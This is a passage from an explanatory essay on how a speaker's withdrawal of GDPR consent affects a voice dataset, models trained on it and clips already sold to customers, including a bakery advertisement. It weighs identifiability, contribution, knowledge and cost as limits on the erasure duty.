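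For an erasure request, it is better to search for her voice directly. Before deleting her voiceprint, the company compares it with every clip in the set and removes the matches. Suppose this flags 300 clips, some of which only sound like her. The company can delete all 300 and generate replacements, leaving the set 0.3% smaller for a short time. False matches matter much less here than in a filter on live output, where each one blocks a customer.

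The search does not resolve the question for software already trained on the set. A speech recogniser produces text, so nobody can make it speak in her voice, and it is unlikely to hold anything recognisable. If the software is another voice generator, the company has to test it as it would the first model. The company should give customers who bought the set a list of the removed clips, which it can do without naming her.

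### Clips that customers already have

Most of the clips the company sold sound nothing like the woman. Her recordings helped train the model that made them, but these clips reveal nothing about her, and the GDPR gives her no right to have them erased. A clip that repeats one of her recordings clearly contains her data. The case is nearly as clear for clips that imitate her, if people would recognise her.

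Responsibility also depends on where the voice came from. The CNIL's draft distinguished between output a model produces from its own memory and output it infers from personal data in the user's prompt. The user is responsible for the second kind. If a customer uploads a sample of the woman's voice and asks for a clip to match, the customer has to justify it, even if the company never had a recording of her.

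The hardest case is a customer who did nothing wrong, such as a bakery chain that bought a radio advertisement on day 300 in which the voice turns out to be recognisably hers. The EDPB expects a company that takes over someone else's model to check how the developer got the data. A similar check on day 300 would have found no problem, because she had agreed. The bakery could learn of the withdrawal only from a notice, and it is hard to see what more it should have done before receiving one.

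After the notice, the bakery needs its own legal ground to keep broadcasting the clip. The GDPR's ground for contracts covers only contracts with the person concerned, and the bakery's was with the speech company. It could claim a legitimate interest in finishing its campaign. She could then object, and if the bakery could easily use another voice, its case for continuing would be weak. It would have a stronger argument for keeping one copy of the advertisement on file for a possible legal dispute. A documentary maker could also invoke the GDPR's exception for freedom of expression.

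The speech company should supply the replacement and pay for swapping it in. It can generate another voice for almost nothing, and it knew when it sold the clip that a speaker might withdraw consent, while the bakery did not know this. Broadcasts from before day 400 are unaffected. Recordings that listeners keep at home are also unaffected, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal use.

### Where the duty could stop

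Without some limit, the woman's withdrawal would extend to every later model derived from her recordings and to everything those models produce. The duty could plausibly stop where nobody can identify her, where her data made no difference, where the holder doesn't know that she withdrew, or where acting would be too burdensome. The table applies each limit on its own to four items.

| Item | Can people identify her? | Did her data contribute? | Does the holder know? | Is it cheap to act? |
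|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's clip, after the notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sold clip in another voice, after a notice | No | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Old weights with her recording in them, on a stranger's laptop | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A clip from an unrelated company that sounds like her by chance | Yes | No | Only if she complains | Yes |

Contribution is the worst limit to use alone. Without a minimum share, the duty would never end, because her recordings contributed a little to everything the model produced. A minimum of, say, 1% would exclude her altogether, even if the model had memorised one of her recordings word for word. Contribution is still useful for deciding what kind of claim she has. The unrelated company in the last row may owe her something under other rules, but it never had her consent, so she could not have withdrawn it.

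Identifiability, the limit the GDPR already uses, is better because it lets people keep the thousands of clips in other voices. But what counts as identifiable changes with technology. A clip that nobody could link to her today may be easy to match in five years, so a company that decided in 2026 that it owed her nothing might have to reconsider.

Knowledge works better as a rule about when the duty starts than as a complete defence. The rule protects the bakery, which could not have known. A complete defence would reward people for avoiding the news, and a company could limit its customers' duties by never telling them. One answer is to treat people as knowing what they could easily have found out. A developer who downloads a model from a page with a prominent withdrawal notice has no excuse. A developer who downloaded it a year earlier and never went back has a better excuse, unless the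 licence required regular checks, as The Stack's terms do.

Articles 17(2) and 19 of the GDPR limit how much a company must spend or do to tell others. They do not say that the company may keep her data itself because erasing it is expensive. Limiting the duty in this way also favours careless companies. A company that sells a model to 40 known customers can reach them all in an afternoon. One that gives the same model to 50,000 anonymous strangers cannot, so it has to do less even though more people have the model.

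A regulator could correct for this by asking how much effort notification would have taken if the company had kept reasonable records, as well as how much it would take now. Under that test, the speech company could not claim disproportionate effort for customers whose addresses it threw away, but it still could for people who copied the weights from one another, because no download log would have recorded them.
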